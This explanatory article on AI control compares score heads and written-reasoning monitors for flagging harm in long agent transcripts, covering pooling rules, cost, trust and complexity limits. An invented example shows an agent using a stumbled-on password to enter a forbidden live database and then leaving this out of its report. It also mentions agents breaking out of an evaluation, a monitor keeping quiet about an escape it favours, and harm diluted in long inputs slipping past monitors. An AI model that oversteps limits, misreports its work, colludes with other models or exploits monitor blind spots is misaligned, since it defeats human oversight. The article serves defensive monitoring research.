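# Score heads and written reasoning: two ways for an AI monitor to judge long agent transcripts

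## What is a score head, what is a reasoning monitor, and why would anyone choose the head?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and reading the results. The full record of a run is its transcript, which holds the user's instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands it issued) and the tool results. Companies that deploy agents want to know in which runs the agent did something harmful, but they have far too many transcripts for people to read. So they use monitors, which are models or classifiers that take in all or part of a transcript and judge whether it shows harmful behaviour. Much of the research on monitors belongs to AI control, the study of how to deploy an agent safely even if it tries to cause harm. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026)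 describes a standard arrangement in which the monitor rates how suspicious each run is and people audit the small share with the highest ratings.

A score head gives those people a single number, while a reasoning monitor gives them a written analysis of the transcript followed by a verdict.

### One run, two outputs

Here is an invented transcript, shortened to eight steps.

1. The user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a company's billing software. The agent may edit the billing folder and run the tests. It may not touch the live customer database.
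2. The agent runs the tests, and one of them fails on a rounding error.
3. It corrects the rounding function.
4. It runs the tests again. The same test now fails because the test database has no table of exchange rates.
5. It searches the project for that table and comes across a settings file with the password to the live database.
6. It logs in to the live database with that password, loosens an access setting there and copies the table out.
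7. It runs the tests once more, and they pass.
8. It tells the user that it fixed a rounding error and that all tests pass.

Hardly any of these commands would look odd alone. The trouble is step 6 read against step 1, and step 8 leaves it out.

A score head might return 0.83 for this run. If the operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.7, the run goes to a reviewer, who gets only the score. The same score could come from a run in which the agent saw the password and left it alone. A reasoning monitor might write that the user ruled out the live database, but the agent entered it at step 6 with a password it had stumbled on, changed a setting there, and left this out of its closing message. It might then rate the run as harmful, 9 out of 10. This analysis could be wrong, but the reviewer can check it against step 6.

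One model can produce both kinds of output. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, ran the same family of models in two formats. In the short format, the model answers 1 or 0, and the score is the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0. In the long format, the model writes out its reasoning and then states a score from 0 to 100. It has to state the score because, once it has written its reasoning, the probability of the final token no longer reflects its confidence.

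### What is inside a score head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a vector for every token, and this vector is often several thousand numbers long. These vectors are called activations, and they encode the information the network has computed about the token and the text before it. The large pretrained network that produces them is called the backbone.

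A score head is a small classifier on top. In its simplest form it takes one activation vector $h$, multiplies it by a vector of learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the method Google DeepMind used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer runs the backbone once over each labelled example, saves the activations from a layer near the middle, and adjusts the head until its scores are close to 1 on harmful examples and 0 on harmless ones. Training changes only the head, and the backbone's weights stay frozen. A head that reads activations this way is also called a probe. Agent transcripts in Ferrao and Kumar's speed benchmark average 12,430 tokens, and each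 token yields a vector, so the head also needs a pooling rule to combine them.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a middle option between keeping the backbone frozen and retraining it fully. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the network computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the two thin matrices together have one sixty-fourth as many numbers as the original. The base of a LoRA model is often called frozen because its stored weights don't change, but the network still behaves differently because the added product changes the activations that every later layer receives.

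Ferrao and Kumar train their monitors, which they call Gleipnir, with LoRA. A Gleipnir monitor reads the transcript once and returns the probability of the token 1 against the token 0, with no analysis. It gives up written reasoning without leaving the model's behaviour alone. A developer can equally do the reverse, by prompting an untouched model to reason. The decisions come apart like this:

| Design | Behaviour of the backbone | Written reasoning | Where the verdict comes from |
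|---|---|---|---|
| Head on the agent itself | unchanged | no | the agent's activations |
| Head on a separate model | unchanged | no | the separate model's activations |
| One-pass LoRA monitor, as in Ferrao and Kumar | changed | no | the separate model's answer probabilities |
| Prompted reasoning monitor | unchanged | yes | the separate model's text |
| Fine-tuned reasoning monitor | changed | yes | the separate model's text |

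### Whose activations the head reads

An agent-side probe reads the activations of the model that is doing the work. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The activations also contain information that no transcript does. If the agent in the example represents internally that its closing message conceals step 6, a probe might detect that, and Ferrao and Kumar cite earlier work on deception as a reason to think such internal signs of intent can be stable. However, the developer needs access to the agent's internals and has to train a new probe for each new agent model. Another reason Ferrao and Kumar avoid activations altogether is that training or an attack can reshape them so that the probe no longer responds.

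A monitor-side head sits on a second model, which receives the transcript as text. It works for any agent whose actions are logged, including one behind another company's interface. The developer can also put instructions before the transcript to tell the second model what to look for. But this head can use only what the transcript shows, and it needs a forward pass, which means running the second model over the whole transcript.

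### Cost

Monitoring is expensive enough that companies limit how much of it they do. According to Ferrao and Kumar, OpenAI puts the overhead of its own monitoring at roughly 20% of the computation it monitors. Kramár and colleagues note that using a second model of comparable ability to check every interaction could double the cost of serving the first. Monitoring can also slow agents down, since some coding products make the agent wait for a separate model to approve each action. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but they were not being run on those evaluations. Ferrao and Kumar do not show that cost was the reason, though cheaper monitors would remove one possible reason for leaving evaluations unmonitored.

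How much computation a head saves depends on which model it is attached to. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B and reported that they use six orders of magnitude less computation than separate language-model monitors. That figure applies to probes attached to the agent itself, because it counts only the probe's own arithmetic and leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which the agent does anyway.

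*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a finer-grained comparison for a related job, detecting attempts to extract weapons information from a chatbot. It expresses each option's computation as a share of the main model's: about 0.1% for a probe, 4.25% for a retrained copy of just the final layer, and between 0.6% and 25% for separate models of increasing size. The first two numbers are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential.

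A monitor-side head saves nothing through reuse, but it does save the time spent writing a rationale. Ferrao and Kumar found that, on the same graphics processor, their base models take about ten times as long over a transcript when they write a rationale before the score. Their headline figure is that the head is 229 times cheaper than the strongest reasoning monitor in their comparison. That figure compares the cost of renting a processor with the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, so it reflects a smaller model and a different way of paying as well as the missing rationale, and the tenfold difference is a better guide to how much the reasoning itself adds.

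### Trust

The other reason for choosing a head is trust, in the narrow sense defined in *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models*, an essay on the research site Alignment Forum. The essay lists ways a strong model might escape while a weak model monitors it. Most are failures of ability: the escape is too subtle, the strong model persuades the weak one to let it pass, or the company's alert budget is too small to include the case. In one scenario, however, the weak model recognises the escape and stays silent because the escape suits its own preferences. The essay calls a monitor trustworthy if it does not do this, even if it is a bad monitor in other ways.

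Nobody can observe that property in a model directly, so Buck Shlegeris's essay *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* argues for testing the model's abilities instead. Developers would quiz the model on how an AI would deceive its trainers, fine-tune it on such questions, and see whether it can answer new ones. If it still cannot do this kind of thinking in a single forward pass, it is very unlikely to be deceiving its trainers. Small, weak models are therefore the trusted ones, and they are the natural choice for monitoring stronger agents.

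Fine-tuning a trusted model undermines that trust, because the earlier tests were run on the model before its weights changed. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0% before, and was more likely to deceive. Someone who fine-tunes a trusted model into a monitor has, strictly speaking, a new model and needs to test it again. A head on frozen weights avoids this problem because the backbone would still answer any prompt exactly as it did before. The only new part is a classifier, in the simplest case a few thousand numbers, which is too small to hold a plan.

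This argument does not apply to LoRA. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-32B gave broadly misaligned answers in 3.4% of cases after LoRA training on insecure code, and in 0.3% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Full fine-tuning also misaligned the model when the training data was openly harmful medical advice, so the results do not show which method is safer in general. They do show that keeping the original weights in storage does not guarantee anything about how the model behaves.

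How much should this worry someone who wants to fine-tune a small monitor? Probably less than these numbers suggest. Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models, and a monitor learns to label bad behaviour, not to produce it. The nearest evidence on labelling comes from Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, who took a 7-billion-parameter model trained to refuse harmful requests and applied LoRA with harmless data. Afterwards the share of harmful requests that succeeded was 66.0% for a model tuned on maths problems and 46.4% for one tuned on code, but only 6.2% for one tuned to sort film reviews into positive and negative. (When a tenth of the film-review data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers, the figure rose to 78.3%, so it matters who supplies the training set.)

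The side effects Martin and Roger measured in actual monitors were lapses in competence. After training on one kind of harm, a model that was asked whether the user was French still answered the question about harm. Another model, trained to flag cyberattacks, began to flag chemical weapons and misinformation even when its prompt covered only cyberattacks. Further training on general instructions largely fixed both problems. Shlegeris's test also already includes fine-tuning the model to plan deception. If a model can't learn this from direct training, a few thousand yes-or-no labels are unlikely to teach it. The realistic drawback of fine-tuning a small monitor is having to run the tests again.

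The argument from freezing also doesn't show that a head is better than a prompted monitor that reasons in writing, though people often take it to. Developers usually build control monitors by prompting a language model, as Martin and Roger point out, and prompting leaves the weights unchanged, just as a head does. Freezing is therefore a reason to prefer a head only over a fine-tuned monitor. A head may have a separate advantage over a reasoning monitor. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay objected that a capable enough model could spread its planning over many forward passes, and a reasoning monitor runs many passes as it writes, while a head has only one. But that advantage would come from giving up the written reasoning, not from freezing the weights.

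A frozen backbone doesn't make the head accurate either. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though the backbone was unchanged. In the billing example, a head could easily have learned to respond to passwords in tool results, which often accompany harm in training data, rather than to an agent overstepping its permission. Its score would then be worthless even if the underlying model were honest.

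### Recall, false positives and the base rate

At a given threshold, a monitor's recall is the share of harmful transcripts it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so neither is very informative without the other.

A third measure, AUROC (the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR), doesn't depend on a single threshold. It equals the probability that a random harmful transcript scores above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless runs score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC covers every threshold, including those that would flag half of all traffic, so it is a poor guide to performance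 at the strict thresholds that operators use. Cunningham and colleagues set it aside for that reason.

Strict thresholds are necessary because harmful runs are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 transcripts are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall at a 1% FPR finds 90 of them, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless transcripts. About 0.9% of the 10,089 alarms are real, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

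Classifiers on live traffic run at far lower rates, and Ferrao and Kumar mention one that refuses 0.05% of requests. At an FPR of 0.05%, the monitor in the example would raise about 500 false alarms. If it still found 90 harmful runs, roughly one alarm in seven would be real, but it would almost certainly find fewer. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations rather than harm itself. They report a mean AUROC above 0.95 for their preferred design on development data, but on the test sets their best probe caught only 43% of cases at an FPR of 1%.

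## How does a score head turn a long transcript into one number?

A transcript becomes a score in four steps. The backbone computes a vector for each token, a feature map transforms each vector, a pooling rule combines them across tokens, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into the score. The pooling rule matters most on long transcripts because it determines whether a few dozen harmful tokens can still affect the score among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones.

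### From activations to token scores

Let $h_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of a transcript with $n$ tokens. Activations also encode earlier text. In the billing example, the agent logs in to the live database at step 6, and the activations there can reflect the ban the user set in step 1, depending on the backbone.

The feature map turns $h_t$ into $y_t = \phi(h_t)$. A linear probe leaves the vector unchanged. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to measure how well a linear boundary separates the classes at each layer of a network. A monitor can also use a more complex feature map. Kramár and colleagues pass each activation through a neural network with two layers of width 100. *Beyond Linear Probes* adds polynomial terms and computes them one after another, so the monitor can stop early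 when a case is clear. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) join the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector, and their probe did worse when they used fewer layers.

The head then multiplies each $y_t$ by a learned vector $v$ to give the token a score, $z_t = v^\top y_t$, which is positive if the token suggests harm. Pooling reduces these scores to one number $z$, and the head returns $s = \sigma(z + b)$.

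Some designs pool the vectors first and then score the result. The order makes no difference with a linear probe and a mean, but it does with a maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes a version that takes the largest value in each dimension separately, so the pooled vector can combine parts of many tokens and match none of them. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) pools vectors twice, over the tokens and then over the layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scoring first is practical because every token keeps its own score, and a developer can display the scores as a heat map over the text.

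### The pooling rules

The mean-pooled linear probe averages the token scores:

$$z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w^\top h_t$$

The score reflects the general level of suspicion across the transcript, but not where the suspicion lies or how concentrated it is. Mild suspicion throughout and strong suspicion in one place can therefore produce the same number.

An exponential moving average updates a running score at each token, and the head takes the highest value that the running score reaches:

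$$m_0 = 0, \qquad m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad z_{\text{EMA}} = \max_t m_t$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value that Kramár and colleagues use, a token's influence halves with every further token. The rule keeps the strongest short burst and forgets what came well before it. Kramár and colleagues credit it to Cunningham and colleagues' earlier study of cheap monitors. The developer trains an ordinary mean probe and switches to the moving average only when running it. (A recurrent head, such as the one in the Iris Cyber Probe, learns what to carry forward instead of applying a fixed $\alpha$.)

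Attention pooling learns which tokens should count. Each of its $K$ attention heads has one vector $q_k$ that sets the weights and another, $v_k$, that sets the scores:

$$z_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_t \exp(q_k^\top y_t)\; v_k^\top y_t}{\sum_t \exp(q_k^\top y_t)}$$

Attention pooling relies on the tokens with large weights and nearly ignores the rest, which works well only if the large weights fall on the right tokens. McKenzie and colleagues show a prompt in which the word "jammer" received a high score but "research" and "purposes" received most of the weight, and the probe rated the prompt as low-stakes. Attention pooling takes little compute to run on a growing transcript. Kramár and colleagues derive an update that stores only two numbers per attention head, a running average and the logarithm of the total weight so far.

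MultiMax, a design by Kramár and colleagues, drops the weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each head:

$$z_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_t \; v_k^\top y_t$$

At most $K$ tokens affect the result. The head discards everything else, including how many other tokens scored almost as high.

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. It averages the scores inside a sliding window of $w$ tokens and takes the highest average:

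$$z_{\text{roll}} = \max_t \; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} z_j$$

Taking the highest average score across short windows of tokens picks out the most suspicious passage and reduces the effect of isolated spikes. McKenzie and colleagues used a window of 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues used a window of 10 and weighted the tokens within it by attention. The weights in each window add up to 1, so the average doesn't depend on the transcript's total length.

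A head can also skip pooling and read only the last token, on the theory that the backbone has gathered everything important there. McKenzie and colleagues tried this too and found that it consistently performed poorly.

### Fifty harmful tokens among 900,000

Suppose a transcript has 900,000 tokens. Fifty of them belong to a harmful request and score +8, and all the others score −2. The mean is

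$$\frac{50 \times 8 + 899{,}950 \times (-2)}{900{,}000} \approx -1.999$$

Suppose a score head averages its token scores, giving each harmless token −2 and each harmful token +8. A 900,000-token transcript with 50 harmful tokens would have a mean of about −1.9994, and a completely harmless one would have a mean of −2. After the logistic function (with $b = 0$), both scores round to 0.119, and no threshold that an operator could realistically set would separate them. In a 200-token prompt, the same 50 harmful tokens would raise the mean to +0.5. At 900,000 tokens, 180,000 would have to be harmful for the mean to reach zero.

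How the other rules differ depends on whether the harmful tokens are next to each other. The last column shows a harmless transcript in which one token scores +8 by accident.

| Pooling rule | 50 harmful tokens in a row | 50 harmful tokens far apart | 1 accidental spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention (weights as explained below) | −1.8 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | +8.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
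| Maximum | +8.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means, $w = 10$ | +8.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The maximum catches the harm wherever it is, but it gives the accidental spike the same score. The rolling mean suppresses the spike, but the same averaging makes it miss harm that is thinly spread. Real token scores vary far more than in this example. The longer a harmless transcript is, the higher its maximum token score is likely to be, which is one way false alarms add up over a long run.

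Attention pooling does surprisingly badly here, given that it is meant to pick out the important tokens. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved why in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024). The weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates a set of numbers and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. In a transcript of $n$ tokens, if the highest and lowest inputs differ by $\delta$, no token can receive a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$. For a fixed $\delta$, every weight therefore shrinks towards zero as the transcript grows.

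How quickly the harmful tokens lose weight as the transcript grows depends on the gap $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured an average gap of 5.69 in the attention heads of Google's Gemma 2B model. The table assumes that a probe has the same gap, and that all 50 harmful tokens get the highest value and all the others the lowest. Even then, the harmful tokens receive only 1.6% of the total weight at 900,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens they would receive 79%, and the pooled score would be +5.9. A gap of about 8.4 would raise the long transcript's score to zero, but training on short prompts probably does little to widen the gap that far, because a smaller gap already works on them.

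Attention pooling can also be hard to train. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared it with mean pooling in probes trained to reproduce a safety classifier's labels, and attention pooling did consistently worse. An attention probe has to learn which tokens to weight as well as how to score them, and it has little to learn from when harmful examples are rare. Balancing harmful and harmless examples helped a lot, but attention pooling still did worse on long completions.

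Dilution can also happen inside the backbone, whose attention layers use the same softmax. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful texts among harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guardrails (language models that label text as safe or unsafe) on the combined text. As its length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, recall fell by about 50 percentage points on average. When they filled the same length with copies of the harmful text, recall fell by only 18 points, so most of the loss came from the shrinking share of harmful text. In the six guardrails they analysed in detail, the last token determines the verdict, as it does in a one-pass LoRA monitor, and its attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its initial level. A head that scores every token is probably less exposed to this, because it reads the activations of the harmful passage directly.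 Splitting the input into chunks helped the guardrails for the same reason that a window helps a head.

The mean can still work well on short texts. McKenzie and colleagues tested conversations of up to 4,000 tokens, and the mean and attention did better than the maximum and the rolling mean. They were looking for high-stakes situations, and the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. A harmful request buried in a million tokens of code, by contrast, takes up only a tiny part of the text.

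### Training a head that reads token by token

A label usually covers a whole transcript, but a head meant to raise an alarm partway through needs a sensible score at every token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues faced this problem when they built probes to monitor Claude's conversations as they unfold. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 0.5, because half of its labels are "harmful".

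They weight the training loss at each position by $\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)$, where $\bar z_t$ is the average token score over the latest 16 tokens and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions with a low score get very little weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large penalty. Like a rolling window, the averaging keeps one token with an abnormal activation from flagging a whole conversation. The weighting and the averaging each reduced the share of successful attacks in their tests, and using both reduced it most. When the probe is running, they replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number.

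### The test on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues' January 2026 study is the most detailed comparison of pooling rules on very long inputs. Their cyberattack probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes were trained on no long prompts, only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns.

To make long harmless prompts for the test data, Kramár and colleagues padded coding requests with public code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, they put a harmful request before, after or inside such code. The test data also includes multi-turn attacks, which are synthetic conversations that start out innocent or ambiguous and escalate. Two further sets contain disguised short attacks. One uses known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), and in the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote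 each attack as part of a story.

For each head they chose the threshold $\tau^*$ that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on separate validation data:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i \,\text{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. One extra false alarm per hundred ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra misses per hundred attacks. The validation data contained only short prompts, so the thresholds also did not account for length.

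The first four rows of the table show the percentage of harmless prompts that each monitor flagged, and the last five show the percentage of attacks that it missed. Kramár and colleagues chose the "rolling attention" design for further experiments, and they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to classify the text.

| Test set | Mean | Moving average | Attention | Attention, trained on long prompts | Rolling attention | Maximum | Prompted Flash |
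|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.88 | 0.3 |
| Security questions, short | 11.41 | 16.78 | 10.07 | 7.04 | 6.71 | 17.45 | 14.09 |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5 | 13.55 | 0.0 | 1.17 | 1.23 | 43.97 | 0.7 |
| Security, several turns | 8.20 | 75.41 | 3.28 | 4.92 | 11.48 | 70.49 | 19.67 |
| Attacks, short | 13.69 | 11.37 | 9.98 | 9.40 | 8.58 | 8.35 | 8.58 |
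| Attacks, long | 99.13 | 1.73 | 87.88 | 1.34 | 3.03 | 0.0 | 6.06 |
| Attacks, several turns | 63.32 | 5.41 | 35.91 | 29.34 | 26.25 | 2.70 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.95 | 2.40 | 3.33 | 2.41 | 0.8 | 8.74 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56 | 14.15 | 43.39 | 35.50 | 42.46 | 3.94 | 20.65 |

The results on long attacks look much like the invented example. The mean missed nearly all of them and plain attention missed 87.88%, while the rules that take a maximum over tokens or windows missed few or none. The paper's text describes attention as prone to false alarms on long inputs, but its figures show no false alarms and many misses. Rolling attention missed 3.03% and Flash missed 6.06%, a difference too small to show that rolling attention is better. Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks fit a test set of 231 attacks, so the difference is probably 7 misses against 14.

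The maximum missed no long attacks but, as expected, flagged many long harmless prompts. It flagged 43.97% of them, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%. Many of these false alarms come from the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues repeated the selection with a weight of 1 for missed attacks instead of 5, which favours stricter thresholds, the false alarm rate fell from 43.97% to 3.82%, and the head still missed only 2.16% of the long attacks. An operator using a maximum should therefore set the threshold on transcripts as long as those the monitor will judge.

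The results on multi-turn attacks are harder to interpret. Rolling attention missed 26.25% of them and Flash only 13.51%, but part of that gap is because Flash is stricter. It also flagged 19.67% of the harmless multi-turn conversations, against 11.48% for rolling attention. The maximum with the stricter threshold is a closer match for Flash. It missed 16.22% of the attacks and flagged 24.59% of the harmless conversations, so Flash is still slightly better on both counts. With only 41 multi-turn attacks in the training data, it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is due to pooling. A developer could collect more examples before giving up on the head.

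Training on long prompts largely solved the problem for plain attention, which then missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts. So attention pooling can handle a million tokens if it is trained on long prompts. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory and have to be moved in and out constantly. Kramár and colleagues also searched for better heads with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its test results. It started from plain attention, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at rules close to MultiMax. The best design was trained without long prompts and missed 4.76% of long attacks, although some long prompts did influence the search.

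A pooling rule that needs less compute can therefore replace most of the compute-heavy training, at least for this kind of attack. In resampling tests, rolling attention beat the mean, the moving average and plain attention more than 99% of the time, but the results did not show which of the top few designs was best. Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini. The study also included tests of passing a probe's uncertain cases to a language model.

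### From user prompts to agent transcripts

Kramár and colleagues monitored what users typed, and only for cyber misuse. They did not test whether a probe can detect an agent's own misconduct or raise an alarm partway through a run, both of which matter for agents. Two features of the long prompts also make the results difficult to transfer to agent transcripts.

Ferrao and Kumar's agent transcripts average 12,430 tokens, about a seventieth of the length of the long prompts here. With the same assumptions as in the worked example, attention pooling would give 50 harmful tokens 54% of the weight in such a transcript and return a score of +3.4. The mean would still be −1.96. Plain attention may be adequate for agent runs of ordinary length, so its 87.88% miss rate is no reason to rule it out.

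The other is that each long attack contains an explicit harmful request in one place, surrounded by irrelevant code. A ten-token window is enough to catch that request. In the billing example, the login command at step 6 is harmful only because of what the user said in step 1, and no short window contains both. Rolling attention could flag that run only if the backbone had already connected the two steps and recorded the conflict in the activations around the login.

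## What can written reasoning do on a long transcript that one pass through a network cannot?

A score head can use only what the backbone computes in one forward pass. In that pass, each layer takes as input the output of the layer below, at the same token and at earlier ones. A network with 32 layers therefore has 32 sequential steps, each building on earlier results. A longer transcript increases the amount of computation done in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps.

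A reasoning monitor gets more rounds of computation by writing. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the first layer can use what the last layer computed. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they put the upper limit at $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens. Lengthening the text from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 raises that limit by only about 1%, from 11,522 to 11,662, whereas each token that a reasoning monitor writes adds another full pass through the network.

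### Five accounts that swap roles

Suppose a user lets an agent reorganise five accounts on a company's server, on the condition that only the account with administrator rights may delete backups. The log records each change as a swap of roles between two accounts. After eight swaps, the agent uses account B to delete a backup. To judge whether the agent broke the condition, a monitor must work out whether account B had administrator rights at that point.

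A reasoning monitor can answer by writing a running table:

| Step | Log entry | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | **admin** | billing | deploy | audit | guest |
| 1 | swap A and C | deploy | billing | **admin** | audit | guest |
| 2 | swap B and D | deploy | audit | **admin** | billing | guest |
| 3 | swap C and E | deploy | audit | guest | billing | **admin** |
| 4 | swap A and B | audit | deploy | guest | billing | **admin** |
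| 5 | swap B and E | audit | **admin** | guest | billing | deploy |
| 6 | swap C and D | audit | **admin** | billing | guest | deploy |
| 7 | swap B and D | audit | guest | billing | **admin** | deploy |
| 8 | swap A and E | deploy | guest | billing | **admin** | audit |

Account D is the administrator at the end, so the agent broke the condition. Each row is easy to work out because it depends only on the row above and one log entry.

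The answer is hard to find without the intermediate rows. The log entries don't name the administrator role, so a monitor can't find the last swap that moved it without knowing who held it at every step. Counting the swaps doesn't work either, because their order matters. If steps 1 and 3 were the only swaps, E would end up as administrator, but in the opposite order, C would. The final position of a light switch is much easier to find, since it depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

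A different log format could make the problem trivial. If the entries read "D is now administrator", the monitor would only have to find the last one. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) similarly observe in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that tracking a chessboard is provably hard when the record gives only each move's start and end squares, but may be easier in standard notation, which also names the piece.

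### The limit on a single pass

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves a limit on what transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can compute without written steps. It compares the transformer with a circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least $k$ of them are 1. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way to the output.

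The theorem assumes that the transformer stores every number in at most $c \log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens and $c$ is a constant. That is enough to store a position in the text but not the whole text. The theorem also assumes that the feedforward parts of the network need only modest memory. Under these conditions, a threshold circuit can compute everything the transformer computes, with a depth that stays constant as $n$ grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. A score head doesn't remove this limit, because the pooling rules described earlier add only sums, weights and maxima, which these circuits can also compute.

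Tracking the five accounts is probably outside this class. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal rely on a 1989 result by David Barrington, who proved that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in a larger class called NC¹. Circuits for NC¹ have gates with only two inputs, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of $n$. If a fixed-depth transformer could track five accounts through a log of any length, the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, but this is a conjecture. (With four accounts, the problem breaks down into a few stages of counting, which threshold circuits can do.)

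*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the work since 2022 and finds that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then asked how much a transformer gains if it may write $t(n)$ intermediate tokens before it answers. Their main result puts it between two standard measures of computing power:

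$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens. It includes every problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. A Turing machine with memory of about $t(n) + \log n$ can solve every problem in the set.

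Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton when the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the input. A finite automaton is a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and updates its state with each symbol it reads. The five accounts form such a machine with 120 states, one for each way of distributing the roles. The proof works much like the running table. The most recent token holds the current state, an attention head finds the next log entry, a feedforward layer looks up the next state, and the model writes it down. With a polynomial number of written tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary algorithms solve in polynomial time.

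A short analysis gains much less. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer stays inside TC⁰, according to a strengthened version of the theorem in Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. So a monitor that writes a three-sentence rationale, however long the transcript is, has the same limit as a score head.

The proofs of the positive results also assume an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight evenly among the highest-scoring tokens, and a slightly more flexible form of normalisation than real models use. They show that suitable network weights exist, but not that training will find them.

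### Whether a recurrent head escapes

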